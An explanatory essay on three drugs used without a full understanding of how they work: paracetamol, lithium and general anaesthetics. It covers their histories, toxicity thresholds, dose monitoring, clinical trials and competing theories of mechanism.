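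The two groups tested paracetamol on different kinds of pain, and it may act differently on each. Jesus and colleagues also did their blocking experiments at 300 mg per kilogram. Mice need larger doses than people because they clear drugs faster, but this dose cooled the mice and made them less active. Neither effect depended on DAGL or CB1, so paracetamol was clearly also acting through something other than the pain-relieving pathway.

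*Analgesic Action of Acetaminophen via Kv7 Channels* (Stampf, Ciotu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that some of paracetamol's pain relief comes from NAPQI, the breakdown product that poisons the liver. NAPQI opens potassium channels that make nerve cells less likely to fire. When the researchers blocked these channels throughout the body, paracetamol relieved less of the pain from inflammation. Blocking them only around the spinal cord made no difference. If the proposal is right, designing a version of paracetamol that forms no NAPQI might remove some of the pain relief along with the liver toxicity.

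Evidence from patients is only beginning to appear. In *Endocannabinoids, perioperative pain, and acetaminophen in patients undergoing total knee arthroplasty* (2026), researchers found that cannabis-like compounds in patients' blood rose after they took paracetamol, then returned to normal within two days of knee replacement surgery. The standard pain treatment combined paracetamol with other drugs, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs or from that of the operation. Behounek's *How Does Acetaminophen Work* (2026), an article from the researchers' university, still describes the drug's action as not fully understood.

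### The discovery of liver damage

Doctors learned that paracetamol could destroy the liver only after about a decade of mass use. *Acute Liver Necrosis Following Overdose of Paracetamol* (Davidson and Eastham, 1966) described two patients who had died after taking too much. Other researchers had just reported dying liver tissue in rats, but nobody had previously noted it in people. By the end of the 1960s, doctors had published 15 cases of overdose, many severe.

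Doctors could discover paracetamol's liver toxicity only when people took overdoses, which were rare until the drug became a household item. The liver disposes of ordinary doses safely, so more years of ordinary use would not have exposed the danger.

### How an overdose kills liver cells

In 1973 a team at the US National Institutes of Health, which included Jerry Mitchell, David Jollow and Bernard Brodie, published a series of animal experiments. Drugs that stimulated certain liver enzymes made the damage worse, and drugs that inhibited those enzymes reduced it. The liver was therefore turning paracetamol into a poison. The team also found that liver cells began to die only after they had used up most of their glutathione, a substance that neutralises reactive chemicals. Chemists later identified the poison as NAPQI.

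At an ordinary dose, the liver attaches sulphate or a sugar-like molecule to most of the paracetamol, and the body excretes the harmless result. Only 5 to 15% becomes NAPQI, according to *Paracetamol Half-Life Declines over Time After an Acute Overdose* (2025), and glutathione neutralises it immediately. After an overdose, the two main routes reach capacity, so the liver turns a larger share of the paracetamol into NAPQI. Once the glutathione runs out, NAPQI binds to the proteins of liver cells and kills the cells.

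Doctors used this account to search for an antidote. Glutathione itself does not enter liver cells easily, so they looked for substances that the cells could turn into glutathione or that could do the same job. In 1974 Laurie Prescott and colleagues in Edinburgh reported success with cysteamine, but it made patients very sick. They then tried acetylcysteine, which supplies the ingredient that liver cells need to make more glutathione and which doctors already used to loosen mucus in the lungs.

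In 1979 Prescott's team reported on 100 severely poisoned patients who had received acetylcysteine. Severe liver damage developed in one of the 62 patients treated within ten hours of the overdose, compared with 33 of 57 earlier patients who had received only supportive care. The groups were not randomly assigned, but chance or differences between the patients could hardly explain such a large gap. Treatment worked best within eight hours and, in this study, had no effect after fifteen.

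*Paracetamol (acetaminophen) poisoning*, from the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service, summarises a history of these discoveries. According to that history, people who come to hospital late still have no effective treatment. The history suggests that manufacturers could add a little cysteine, one of the building blocks of glutathione, to every tablet.

### Deciding whom to treat

People who have taken a dangerous overdose often feel fairly well for the first day, and many can't say how much they took, so doctors need a measurement that predicts liver damage. In 1975 the toxicologists Barry Rumack and Henry Matthew published a chart of the concentration of paracetamol in the blood against the hours since the overdose. They drew a line on it from 200 mg per litre at four hours to 50 at twelve, halving every four hours. Patients above the line were at high risk of liver damage. Ordinary doses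 seldom take the blood level above 20 mg per litre, according to *Paracetamol self-poisoning*.

The biochemistry of NAPQI explains why a high paracetamol level is dangerous, but Rumack and Matthew placed the line based on the outcomes of earlier patients. The line is an empirical law, valid only for a single overdose taken at a known time. *A clinical and safety review of paracetamol and ibuprofen in children* warns that a low reading does not rule out poisoning in someone who has taken too much over several days.

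The line also missed some people within that range. London doctors reported in *Deaths from low dose paracetamol poisoning* that patients below the standard treatment line could develop liver failure. American doctors had already adopted a line 25% lower as a precaution, and in 2012 British regulators lowered theirs to 100 mg per litre at four hours. As a result, hospitals treat more people who would have recovered without treatment.

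### A narrow margin

The recommended maximum for an adult is 4 g a day, or eight 500 mg tablets. *Investigation of the Effects of Artemisinin on Acetaminophen-Induced Acute Liver Toxicity* (2026) puts the level of high risk at more than 12 g within 24 hours, or a single dose of at least 250 mg per kilogram, which is 17.5 g for someone who weighs 70 kg. The high-risk amount over a day is therefore about three times the recommended maximum, a small margin for a drug that people take without supervision.

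The margin between a safe dose and a toxic one is even smaller for some patients. Malnourished people have less glutathione, and heavy drinking and certain medicines can increase the share of the drug that becomes NAPQI. Mallet and colleagues advise lower doses for such patients. Even the official maximum of 4 g a day strains some healthy livers. In a 2006 trial led by Paul Watkins, more than 30% of volunteers who took that dose for two weeks had liver enzymes in their blood at over three times the normal limit, although none became ill.

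### Smaller packs and weaker pills

In the 1990s, Britain had about 70,000 cases of paracetamol self-poisoning a year. In September 1998 the government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. A pack of 16 holds 8 g, which is below the high-risk level for most adults, while a pack of 32 holds 16 g. The government limited pack sizes because many people who overdose do so on impulse, with whatever is in the house.

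Keith Hawton and colleagues assessed the law in 2013 by comparing deaths in England and Wales with the number predicted from earlier trends. They estimated 765 fewer deaths over about eleven years, a fall of 43%. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61%, but the number of transplants did not clearly change.

This kind of analysis depends on an assumption about how the earlier trend would have continued. Hawton and colleagues checked whether a general fall in suicide could explain the result and found that it made little difference. However, a 2006 study by Nicholas Bateman and colleagues found no lasting benefit in Scotland, where the same limits applied. The law probably saved lives, but the figure of 765 is less certain than it looks.

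Paracetamol is the leading cause of acute liver failure in the United States, and Dvorakova and colleagues put the number of deaths at around 500 a year. In 2005 Anne Larson and colleagues reported that paracetamol was responsible for 42% of 662 cases of acute liver failure at American hospitals. Almost half of the patients in the paracetamol group had overdosed by accident, and more than a third of these accidental cases involved taking two or more products containing the drug at once. Some patients may not have realised that their prescription opioid painkiller and their cold remedy both contained paracetamol.

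In January 2011 the FDA asked manufacturers to limit prescription combination pills to 325 mg of paracetamol each. Many had contained 500 mg or more. Babak Orandi and colleagues reported in 2023 that hospital admissions for poisoning with paracetamol and opioids together rose before the announcement and fell afterwards. Doctors also began to prescribe fewer opioids during those years, so the limit may explain only part of the fall.

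### Pregnancy and autism

On 22 September 2025 President Donald Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, saying it was linked to autism. The FDA began to change the drug's label the same day, but wrote to doctors that nobody had shown that paracetamol causes autism. Obstetricians' organisations objected to the president's advice. Paracetamol had been the recommended painkiller in pregnancy for decades (*Presentations Related to Acute Paracetamol Intoxication in an Urban Emergency Department*, 2019). The main alternatives, such as ibuprofen, can harm the fetus in later pregnancy, and an untreated high fever also carries risks.

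The concern had some evidence behind it. In August 2025 Diddier Prada and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of paracetamol in pregnancy and disorders of brain development, and more than half reported a link. But the infections, fevers and chronic pain that women take paracetamol for might themselves affect the child, or might be more common in families with a genetic tendency to autism.

Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, because siblings usually grow up in the same home. Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues did this in 2024 with records of almost 2.5 million children born in Sweden. Across all families, children whose mothers had taken paracetamol during pregnancy had a 5% higher rate of autism. Among siblings, the difference disappeared (hazard ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This suggests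 that the original link came from differences between families.

Sibling comparisons can't adjust for something that differed between the two pregnancies, such as a serious infection. The Swedish records also listed paracetamol use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, while surveys in other countries found it in around half. Many mothers counted as non-users had presumably taken some, which would tend to hide a real effect, especially in sibling comparisons. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a very small one or one that requires long use.

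*Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) and the Developing Brain* (2021) describes several ways in which AM404 and NAPQI could act on signalling in the brain. But researchers have not settled which of these matter in adults at ordinary doses, so they can't yet use them to work out whether the drug affects a fetus.

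## Lithium and the control of its dose by blood tests

Lithium is a metal whose salts psychiatrists prescribe for bipolar disorder. People with this illness have periods of depression and periods of mania, in which they may hardly sleep, talk without stopping and act recklessly. Lithium calms mania and makes further episodes less likely. An effective dose is close to a toxic one, so doctors measure the lithium in a patient's blood and adjust the dose. Nobody has shown how the drug steadies mood, which is why some defenders of black-box AI cite it as a precedent.

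### Cade's guinea pigs

In the late 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade experimented in an unused hospital kitchen near Melbourne. He believed that people with mania had too much of some normal bodily substance, and he hoped to find it in their urine. He injected urine into guinea pigs, and urine from manic patients seemed to kill them at smaller doses than urine from other people. The poison turned out to be urea, but manic patients had no more of it in their urine than anyone else. Cade therefore looked for something that made urea more toxic, and one candidate was uric acid.

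Uric acid hardly dissolves in water, so Cade used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The mixture was less toxic than he expected. In his next experiments, described in Schioldann's *Cade's choice of lithium*, an injection of urea killed five of ten guinea pigs, but all ten survived when he added lithium carbonate. He then gave lithium carbonate alone, and after about two hours the animals became sluggish and unresponsive. Cade took this for a calming effect and decided to try lithium in mania.

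Very little of this reasoning has survived. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) calls Cade's ideas about uric acid completely false. Mogens Schou, the Danish researcher who later did most to establish the treatment, could make guinea pigs lethargic only with strongly toxic doses. He concluded that Cade's animals had been poisoned, according to Schioldann's *Attempts at replicating Cade's observations in guinea pigs*. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) recounts that the Danish doctor Carl Lange had already recommended lithium for recurring depression in 1886, because he mistakenly thought uric acid caused it.

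Cade first took lithium himself for two weeks, and in March 1948 he began giving it to patients. All ten patients with mania improved within days or a couple of weeks, and those who stopped taking it became ill again (Schioldann, *Cade’s clinical trial of lithium*). Three patients with depression did not change. Cade had no comparison group, but his first patient, W.B., had been manic for five years and was back at work within four months.

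### Deaths from lithium

W.B. took his lithium irregularly, relapsed when he stopped and often felt sick when he resumed. In May 1950, after Cade had restarted the drug once more, W.B. had three fits and died. Schioldann reports in *Cade’s first lithium patient, W.B* that Cade recorded lithium poisoning as the first cause of death but never published this. Cade gave up using lithium and discouraged others from trying it.

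By then lithium had also killed people in the United States. Doctors often tell patients with heart disease or high blood pressure to avoid salt, and in 1948 manufacturers began selling these patients lithium chloride as a substitute. In February 1949 Time reported that two users had died and five others were ill, apparently from the product. The FDA had it taken off the market and then banned lithium altogether. According to Schioldann's *The lithium toxicity scare*, the ban lasted until 1970.

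These customers were among the people most at risk from lithium. The kidneys treat lithium much like sodium, and when the body is short of sodium they retain more of both. Patients on low-salt diets, some perhaps with weak kidneys, were sprinkling lithium on every meal, and nobody was measuring how much stayed in their blood.

### The therapeutic window

In Melbourne, the psychiatrist Charles Noack and the physiologist Edward Trautner thought lithium might be usable if they could measure it. They could use a new instrument, the flame photometer, which identifies metals in a sample by the light they give off when heated. They gave Cade's doses to 100 patients, took blood samples, and reduced or stopped the drug when a patient showed signs of poisoning. None of the patients died. The average blood level was about 1.0 millimole per litre (mmol/L), although one patient reached 2.1 without signs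 of poisoning.

Psychiatrists now usually aim for a blood lithium level of 0.6 to 1.0 mmol/L, the range Lees gives in *Lithium* for preventing mania. Signs of poisoning, such as a coarse tremor, vomiting and unsteadiness, become common above about 1.5 mmol/L, and levels above 2 can be life-threatening. Toxicity usually starts at only 1.5 times the top of the target range, whereas the margin for paracetamol is threefold.

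Doctors take the blood sample twelve hours after the last dose. The level of lithium in the blood rises steeply after a tablet and then falls as the drug spreads into the tissues, so a sample taken after two hours could look too high even if the patient's dose is right. A fixed delay makes each reading comparable with earlier ones and with the target.

The effect of a dose depends heavily on the kidneys, which remove almost all the lithium that leaves the body. If a patient takes the same amount every day, the level settles at the point where the kidneys excrete as much as the patient takes in:

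steady level = dose rate ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood plasma from which the kidneys remove all the lithium in a given time. A patient who takes 1,000 mg of lithium carbonate a day (about 27 mmol of lithium) and has a clearance of 34 litres a day will have an average blood level of 27 ÷ 34, or 0.8 mmol/L. If another drug halves the clearance to 17 litres a day, the same dose produces a level of 1.6 mmol/L, which is in the toxic range.

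The rise takes several days. Lithium typically has a half-life of about 24 hours, and halving its clearance doubles this to 48. The level would reach 1.2 after two days, 1.4 after four and 1.5 after six, so someone with a normal result on Monday could be in danger by Sunday. Britain's guideline body, NICE, recommends a test a week after every change of dose, then one every three months in the first year and every six months after that for most people. Routine tests would probably miss this patient, so doctors also need to test whenever they add a drug that slows lithium's removal, such as ibuprofen or certain blood-pressure medicines, and to warn patients about dehydration.

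Blood tests can reveal a dangerous rise in lithium before the patient feels ill. Doctors can interpret the results because they understand how lithium leaves the body, even though they don't know how it affects mood. But the blood level is an imperfect guide to the amount in the brain. Schou and his colleagues judged that measuring it could not replace examining the patient, and doctors have since described poisoning at levels within the normal range.

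Even at a correct blood level, lithium taken for years can reduce kidney function, make the thyroid gland underactive and raise calcium in the blood by overstimulating the parathyroid glands. NICE recommends checking all three every six months. Doctors can treat an underactive thyroid with hormone tablets, but lost kidney function may not return. Belmaker, who still prescribes lithium, writes that dialysis and transplants have become a real issue among his long-term patients.

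### Trials

Schou read the Australian reports and thought them promising but not rigorous enough. In 1954 he and his colleagues published a trial of 38 patients with mania. Some knew they were receiving lithium, while others alternated between lithium and a placebo every two weeks, and a coin toss decided which came first. Lees reports that 14 patients clearly improved, 18 possibly improved and 6 did not. Some of the 18 might have recovered without lithium, since episodes of mania end by themselves.

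Showing that lithium prevents episodes was harder, because researchers had to compare long stretches of illness. In 1967 Schou and the psychiatrist Poul Baastrup reported that patients had relapsed every eight months on average before taking lithium and every 60 to 85 months while taking it. British critics objected that the study had no placebo group, and that people who start treatment after a bad period may improve whatever they take.

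Baastrup, Schou and colleagues answered in 1970 with a discontinuation trial. They took 84 patients who had been on lithium for at least a year and secretly switched some of them to a placebo. To limit the harm, they ended each patient's trial at the first relapse and restarted lithium. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on placebo had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 on lithium.

This result may overstate how well lithium protects patients, because stopping the drug may itself provoke an episode. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* describes a five-year study of 64 patients, in which 94% of those who stopped lithium within two weeks relapsed, compared with 53% of those who reduced it more slowly. In the 1970 trial, though, relapses were no more frequent in the first month after the switch than in the next four. Patients also relapsed at about the same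 rate as before they ever took lithium, 16% a month compared with 14%. Relapses provoked by stopping the drug are therefore unlikely to account for most of the difference.

Later trials mostly support a benefit, though a smaller one. *Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders* pooled placebo-controlled trials and found that patients on lithium were 1.69 times as likely as those on placebo to finish the trial without a mood episode. They were also about a third more likely to drop out for reasons other than an episode, presumably often because of side effects.

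In the BALANCE trial, published in 2010, researchers randomly assigned 330 people to lithium, valproate (an epilepsy drug that also steadies mood) or both, and followed them for up to two years. Of those on lithium, 41% needed no new treatment for a mood episode, compared with 31% on valproate and 46% on both. Patients and doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking, and the difference between lithium alone and valproate alone was only just statistically significant. Belmaker thinks this difference is too small to decide the choice for an individual patient, and regards lithium as one of several good treatments.

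### Suicide

Many studies of health records have found fewer suicides among people taking lithium. Such studies can be misleading, because doctors may avoid giving a drug that is lethal in overdose to the patients they worry about most. Belmaker suggests that the difference could also arise because patients on lithium see a doctor more often for their blood tests. He points out that clozapine, the only other drug reputed to reduce suicide, also requires frequent blood tests and has little else in common with lithium.

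Randomised trials remove both problems but contain few suicides. In 2013 Andrea Cipriani and colleagues pooled the available trials and found far lower odds of suicide on lithium than on placebo (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.66). The interval is wide because there were few deaths.

The largest trial designed to test whether lithium prevents suicidal events found no benefit. Ira Katz and colleagues reported in 2022 on 519 US veterans who had recently attempted suicide or entered hospital to prevent an attempt. The veterans took either lithium or a placebo for a year, in addition to their usual care. The researchers stopped the trial early because lithium showed no sign of helping. In all, 127 people had another suicidal event, at almost the same rate in both groups (hazard ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.55). But most of these veterans had depression without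 mania, and their average lithium level was only about 0.5 mmol/L. The result is therefore good evidence against adding low-dose lithium for patients like them, and much weaker evidence about full doses in bipolar disorder.

### Inositol and GSK-3

For about two decades the leading explanation of lithium's effect was inositol depletion. To pass on certain signals, a nerve cell breaks down a fatty molecule in its membrane, and it needs inositol, a sugar-like substance, to rebuild that molecule. Lithium inhibits an enzyme that recycles inositol at concentrations of the drug found in treated patients. The busiest cells should run short of inositol first, which would explain how lithium could calm an overactive brain while having little effect on a normal one.

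Some tests supported the idea. Extra inositol reversed some of lithium's effects on rodents, and mice without the gene for the enzyme behaved in some ways like mice on lithium. *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* adds that valproate and carbamazepine, two chemically different mood stabilisers, also lower inositol. But ebselen, which inhibits the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, did not reproduce lithium's effects in an important animal test that Belmaker's laboratory published in 2020. This result weakens the theory but does not disprove it, because ebselen has other actions that might have masked the effect.

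The main rival theory concerns GSK-3, an enzyme that modifies many other proteins and influences how nerve cells grow, survive and communicate. In 1996 two groups found that lithium inhibits it. Valproate appeared to inhibit it too, which raised hopes of a common mechanism. However, direct inhibition requires about 2 mmol/L of lithium, a level that may seriously poison patients. Lithium may also inhibit GSK-3 indirectly, by increasing a chemical change that switches the enzyme off, as *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* describes. In that case a lower concentration might be enough.

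The obvious test would be to give patients another drug that inhibits GSK-3 in the brain and see whether their mania subsides. Belmaker reports that chemists have not produced a suitable one after more than twenty years of effort.

### Body clocks and mitochondria

Lithium also changes the daily rhythms of cells and animals, and GSK-3 acts on some of the proteins that keep those rhythms. Lithium could plausibly affect mood this way, because people often sleep very little during mania, and a lost night's sleep can set off an episode. In 2019 Michael McCarthy and colleagues compared patients who had done well on lithium with patients who had not. Those who had done well were more often morning people, and skin cells grown from them were more likely to have a short daily cycle. This doesn't show that lithium works by changing body clocks.

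Other researchers have looked at mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. In 2015 Jerome Mertens and colleagues turned skin cells from six people with bipolar disorder into nerve cells. The nerve cells had abnormal mitochondria and fired too readily. Lithium reduced the excess firing in cells from patients who had responded to the drug, but not in cells from patients who hadn't. This study comes closer to a useful test than most because it links the drug's effect on cells to its effect on the patients they came from, but six is a very small sample. The study also doesn't show whether the abnormal mitochondria caused the excess firing.

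### Many effects without an explanation

Belmaker observes that each generation of researchers has found lithium acting on whatever system was then popular to study, from signalling chemicals in the 1960s to genes in the 1990s. One reason is that lithium is a small charged atom much like sodium and magnesium, which cells use everywhere. Most psychiatric drugs fit particular receptors and work at concentrations thousands of times lower than lithium does. At the levels patients need, lithium affects many processes at once, and most of these effects may be unrelated to mood.

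To show that one of them produces the benefit, researchers would need to find that it occurs at ordinary doses, that blocking it stops lithium from working, and that causing it in some other way helps patients. No candidate has passed all three tests. Lithium may also work through several effects together, in which case blocking just one might change little.

Recent reviews describe lithium's mechanism differently. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder* lists GSK-3 inhibition among its key mechanisms, while *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* describes several converging actions inside the cell. *Lithium Augmentation in Treatment‐Resistant Depression* calls the mechanism "incompletely understood". Belmaker advises against teaching medical students any single mechanism as the explanation.

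### Predicting who will respond

Doctors do not know which fault lithium corrects, so they cannot test patients for it. They have to prescribe the drug and wait, often for many months, to see whether it works, because a patient who has episodes once a year can stay well for some time by chance.

Genetics has so far done little to help predict who will respond to lithium. In 2016 an international group compared the genes of 2,563 patients with how well they had done on lithium and found a single region associated with response. Belmaker thinks this region is unlikely to explain much of the variation in response. The best predictor is still the history of the illness. People who recover fully between episodes and have few other psychiatric problems tend to do well, but they might do well on any treatment, and researchers have rarely checked whether the same features predict the response to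 valproate or other drugs. Bipolar disorder may also be several illnesses with different causes, and lithium may treat only some of these illnesses.

### Lithium and Alzheimer's disease

In August 2025 Liviu Aron, Bruce Yankner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a shortage of the brain's own lithium may contribute to Alzheimer's disease. Everyone gets traces of lithium from food and water. The team measured 27 metals in brain tissue from people who had died, and lithium was the only one clearly lower in those with early memory problems. Some of the lithium was trapped in amyloid, the protein that clumps in the disease. When the researchers fed mice a diet that halved the lithium in their brains, the animals developed more amyloid and worse memory, partly because the enzyme GSK-3 became more active. Small doses of lithium orotate, a salt that binds less to amyloid, prevented and reversed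 much of the damage in mice.

Belmaker objects that the doses were about a thousandth of those used in psychiatry, far too low to inhibit GSK-3 in any laboratory test, and that orotate can't be special because every lithium salt releases the same lithium in the stomach. The first objection is a serious problem for the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't refute the results in mice. The second can be tested by experiment, and the *Nature* team found that orotate worked better in mice than lithium carbonate. The team treated no patients, and earlier trials of lithium in people with Alzheimer's disease have mostly been negative.

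## General anaesthesia and how its death rate fell

General anaesthesia is a temporary loss of consciousness that doctors produce with drugs so that a patient feels nothing, remembers nothing and lies still during an operation. Surgeons have relied on it since the 1840s, and psychiatrists use it for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). Patients inhale some anaesthetics, such as nitrous oxide and isoflurane, and receive others, such as propofol, through a vein. Anaesthesia is now at least ten times safer than it was in the 1950s, but researchers still disagree about how the drugs remove consciousness. Čižmáriková, Habala and Valentová judge in *General Anesthetics* (2025) that no reliable general theory is in sight.

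### Solubility in oil

Around 1900 the pharmacologist Hans Meyer and the biologist Ernest Overton independently found a rule that predicts an anaesthetic's strength. Meyer put tadpoles in solutions of various substances and measured the concentration that anaesthetised them. The more readily a substance dissolved in olive oil rather than water, the less of it he needed. The rule held for alcohols, ethers, ketones and other chemically dissimilar substances.

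Anaesthetists now express the strength of an inhaled anaesthetic as its minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon makes an incision. A potent drug has a low MAC. The oil/gas coefficient measures how well the drug dissolves in oil. A value of 220 means that a litre of olive oil holds 220 times as much of the drug as a litre of the gas above it. Multiplying the MAC by this coefficient gives the concentration that the drug would reach in oil at its MAC. If Meyer and Overton were right, this product should be about the same for every drug. The teaching notes *pharmacology inhalant anesthetics* give the values needed to check this for three gases.

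| Gas | Oil/gas coefficient | MAC (% of one atmosphere) | Product (atmospheres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 1.4 | 105 | 1.47 |
| Cyclopropane | 11.5 | 9.2 | 1.06 |
| Halothane | 220 | 0.75 | 1.65 |

Halothane is 140 times as potent as nitrous oxide, but the product of MAC and oil/gas coefficient varies only 1.6-fold across the three gases. Someone with these figures could therefore estimate the MAC of a fourth gas from its solubility alone. Isoflurane has an oil/gas coefficient of about 97, and dividing the average product, 1.39, by 97 gives a predicted MAC of 1.4%. The measured value is 1.17%. The estimate is close enough for a chemist looking for new anaesthetics but not for dosing a patient, so anaesthetists use the measured MAC.

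MAC has made dosing much more exact. Machines measure the concentration of anaesthetic in each exhaled breath, and the anaesthetist can compare it with the MAC for someone of the patient's age. Doses of different gases also add up, so half a MAC of one plus half a MAC of another has about the effect of one MAC of either. This is useful with nitrous oxide, which can't reach its MAC at normal air pressure.

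MAC is based on movement, however, and people lose consciousness at lower doses. According to *A pressure-reversible cellular mechanism of general anesthetics*, half of patients stop responding to spoken commands at 0.3 to 0.5 MAC. In 1993 Ira Rampil and colleagues removed the forebrains of rats and found that the MAC of isoflurane barely changed. The drug must therefore stop movement lower in the nervous system, mostly in the spinal cord, so a theory that explained MAC might still not explain unconsciousness.

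### Exceptions to the rule

Lengthening an alcohol's chain of carbon atoms makes the alcohol more soluble in oil. Its potency as an anaesthetic also rises, as the rule predicts, but only up to a certain length. Longer alcohols dissolve even better in oil but do not anaesthetise at all.

Other exceptions came from compounds rich in fluorine and chlorine. *Polyhalogenated and perfluorinated compounds that disobey the Meyer-Overton hypothesis* (1994) describes tests of fourteen of them on rats. Nine had some anaesthetic effect, but the product of MAC and solubility ranged from 3.7 to 24.8 atmospheres, compared with 1.8 for ordinary anaesthetics. The other five had none, although they dissolved in fat and reached the brain. They made the rats excitable and tended to increase the amount of the anaesthetic desflurane that the rats needed.

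The rule is thus a good empirical law within a limited range. These exceptions did little harm in surgery, because doctors test each new drug before relying on it. The exceptions did more damage to the explanation Meyer and Overton had drawn from the rule.

### From fats to proteins

A nerve cell's membrane is made largely of fatty molecules. Meyer and Overton thought that anaesthetics dissolve in this fat and disturb the cell once enough has built up. Later researchers proposed that the dissolved drug makes the membrane swell, and that the swelling stops the proteins embedded in it from working. Their evidence was that high pressure, which should squeeze the membrane back, wakes anaesthetised animals. But a small rise in body temperature disturbs the membrane about as much as an anaesthetic does, and a mild fever doesn't make people unconscious.

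The biophysicists Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the law didn't require a membrane. *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984) reported their experiments on luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, in a fat-free solution. Anaesthetics halved its activity at almost exactly the concentrations that anaesthetise animals, over a 100,000-fold range of potency. They did this by occupying the pocket where the firefly's fuel molecule normally binds. The pocket had room for only one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one. Franks and Lieb's *Mapping of general anaesthetic target sites* (1985) explained the cutoff by the pocket's limited size, since lengthening a molecule that already fills the pocket doesn't make it more potent.

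People have no luciferase, so the experiment could not identify the protein that matters in the brain. It did show that a law based on solubility in oil is compatible with drugs that act on proteins, as long as the proteins have greasy pockets. Mirror-image forms of a drug provide further evidence for action on proteins, because they dissolve equally well in fat but a protein pocket can distinguish between them. Čižmáriková and colleagues report that one form of isoflurane was about twice as effective as its mirror image on two kinds of channel in mollusc nerve cells.

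Most researchers now look for the explanation in the proteins that nerve cells use to signal to each other. The main candidate is the GABA-A receptor, which quietens a nerve cell when the chemical GABA binds to it. Propofol and many other anaesthetics strengthen this effect. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed one amino acid in the receptor in mice. Propofol no longer stopped the mice from pulling away from a painful stimulus, which is strong evidence that it works through this receptor. The inhaled anaesthetics halothane and enflurane lost only a little of their effect in these mice, so they must rely largely on something else. Ketamine mainly blocks a different protein, the NMDA receptor, which excites nerve cells.

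Fats may still play a part in how anaesthetics work. In 2020 Mahmud Pavel and colleagues reported that inhaled anaesthetics disrupt organised patches of fat in the cell membrane, releasing an enzyme that opens a potassium channel and makes the cell less active.

### How consciousness is lost

*Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* (2026) questions even the standard account of propofol by comparing the concentrations at which the drug has half its maximum effect on various proteins. That concentration was 5.44 micromoles per litre for the most common GABA-A receptor in the human brain, but only 3.13 for blocking a type of nicotinic receptor and 4.19 for blocking a channel called HCN1. By that measure, calling propofol a GABA drug is no more accurate than calling it a nicotinic one. However, the differences are small, and the protein that a drug affects at the lowest dose need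 not be the one that causes unconsciousness. Jurd's mice are better evidence because the researchers changed one receptor and watched what happened to the animal.

Knowing the receptor would still not explain how quieting a nerve cell makes a person unconscious. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (2025) describes two different routes. Propofol and similar drugs produce slow, synchronised waves across the brain and disrupt communication between its frontal and parietal regions. Ketamine blocks cells that normally restrain the cortex, leaving it overexcited and out of sync with the thalamus, the relay station beneath it.

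*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025) presents a computer model meant to connect receptors to whole-brain activity. The model represents propofol by making inhibitory signals last longer and ketamine by making excitatory signals shorter. Weaker excitation is nearly the opposite of the overexcited cortex in the other account of ketamine. Both accounts could be true of different cells or doses, but the disagreement shows how little is settled about ketamine, one of the best-studied drugs.

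A few researchers still hope to find a single target. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) argues from the Meyer–Overton law that such varied drugs probably act on one protein, and proposes microtubules, which form part of a cell's internal skeleton. The luciferase result weakens this argument. A firefly protein with no role in human consciousness fits the law, so many brain proteins could fit it too.

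### Death rates

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 1999) recounts how fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died in 1848 within minutes of inhaling chloroform for an operation on her toe. Her doctor had nothing to monitor her with except perhaps a finger on her pulse.

Beecher and Todd (1954) published the first large count a century later, in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*. They examined 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients at ten American university hospitals and attributed one death per 1,560 patients to anaesthesia, including deaths in which it was an important contributor but not the main cause. They estimated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952.

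*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million general anaesthetics and counted three kinds of death separately. The figures are deaths per million anaesthetics, mostly within a day or two of the operation.

| Period | Anaesthesia alone | Anaesthesia contributed | Any cause |
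|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 650 | 10,603 |
| 1970s–80s | 52 | 323 | 4,533 |
| 1990s–2000s | 34 | 143 | 1,176 |

Deciding that anaesthesia alone killed someone takes judgement, and this was not done the same way in every study. The researchers also couldn't adjust properly for the type of operation. But patients became sicker over these decades, which should have pushed the rates up, so the fall is very unlikely to be an artefact.

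*Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), a report from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, counts 164 anaesthesia-related deaths in about 10.5 million procedures in Australia from 2018 to 2020, or one in 63,999. Reviewers attributed 30 of them to anaesthesia alone, or about one in 350,000 procedures. The report leaves out Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, and reviewers probably missed some deaths elsewhere. It also covers all recorded anaesthetic procedures, whereas Bainbridge and colleagues counted general anaesthetics, so its rates aren't directly comparable with theirs.

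Potentially serious complications are still common. They occurred in one in 18 procedures in British survey data (Association of Anaesthetists, *National analysis suggests that potentially serious complications occur in 1 in 18*, 2023). Most patients survive them because someone notices the problem and treats it.

### Oxygen and the physiology of breathing

Inhaled anaesthetics have a small safety margin. Čižmáriková and colleagues put the ratio of a dangerous dose to an effective one at between 2 and 4, and they credit much of the progress in safety to specialist anaesthetists, monitoring and strict standards. Newer drugs also helped by replacing ether and cyclopropane, which could explode, and halothane, which sometimes damaged the liver.

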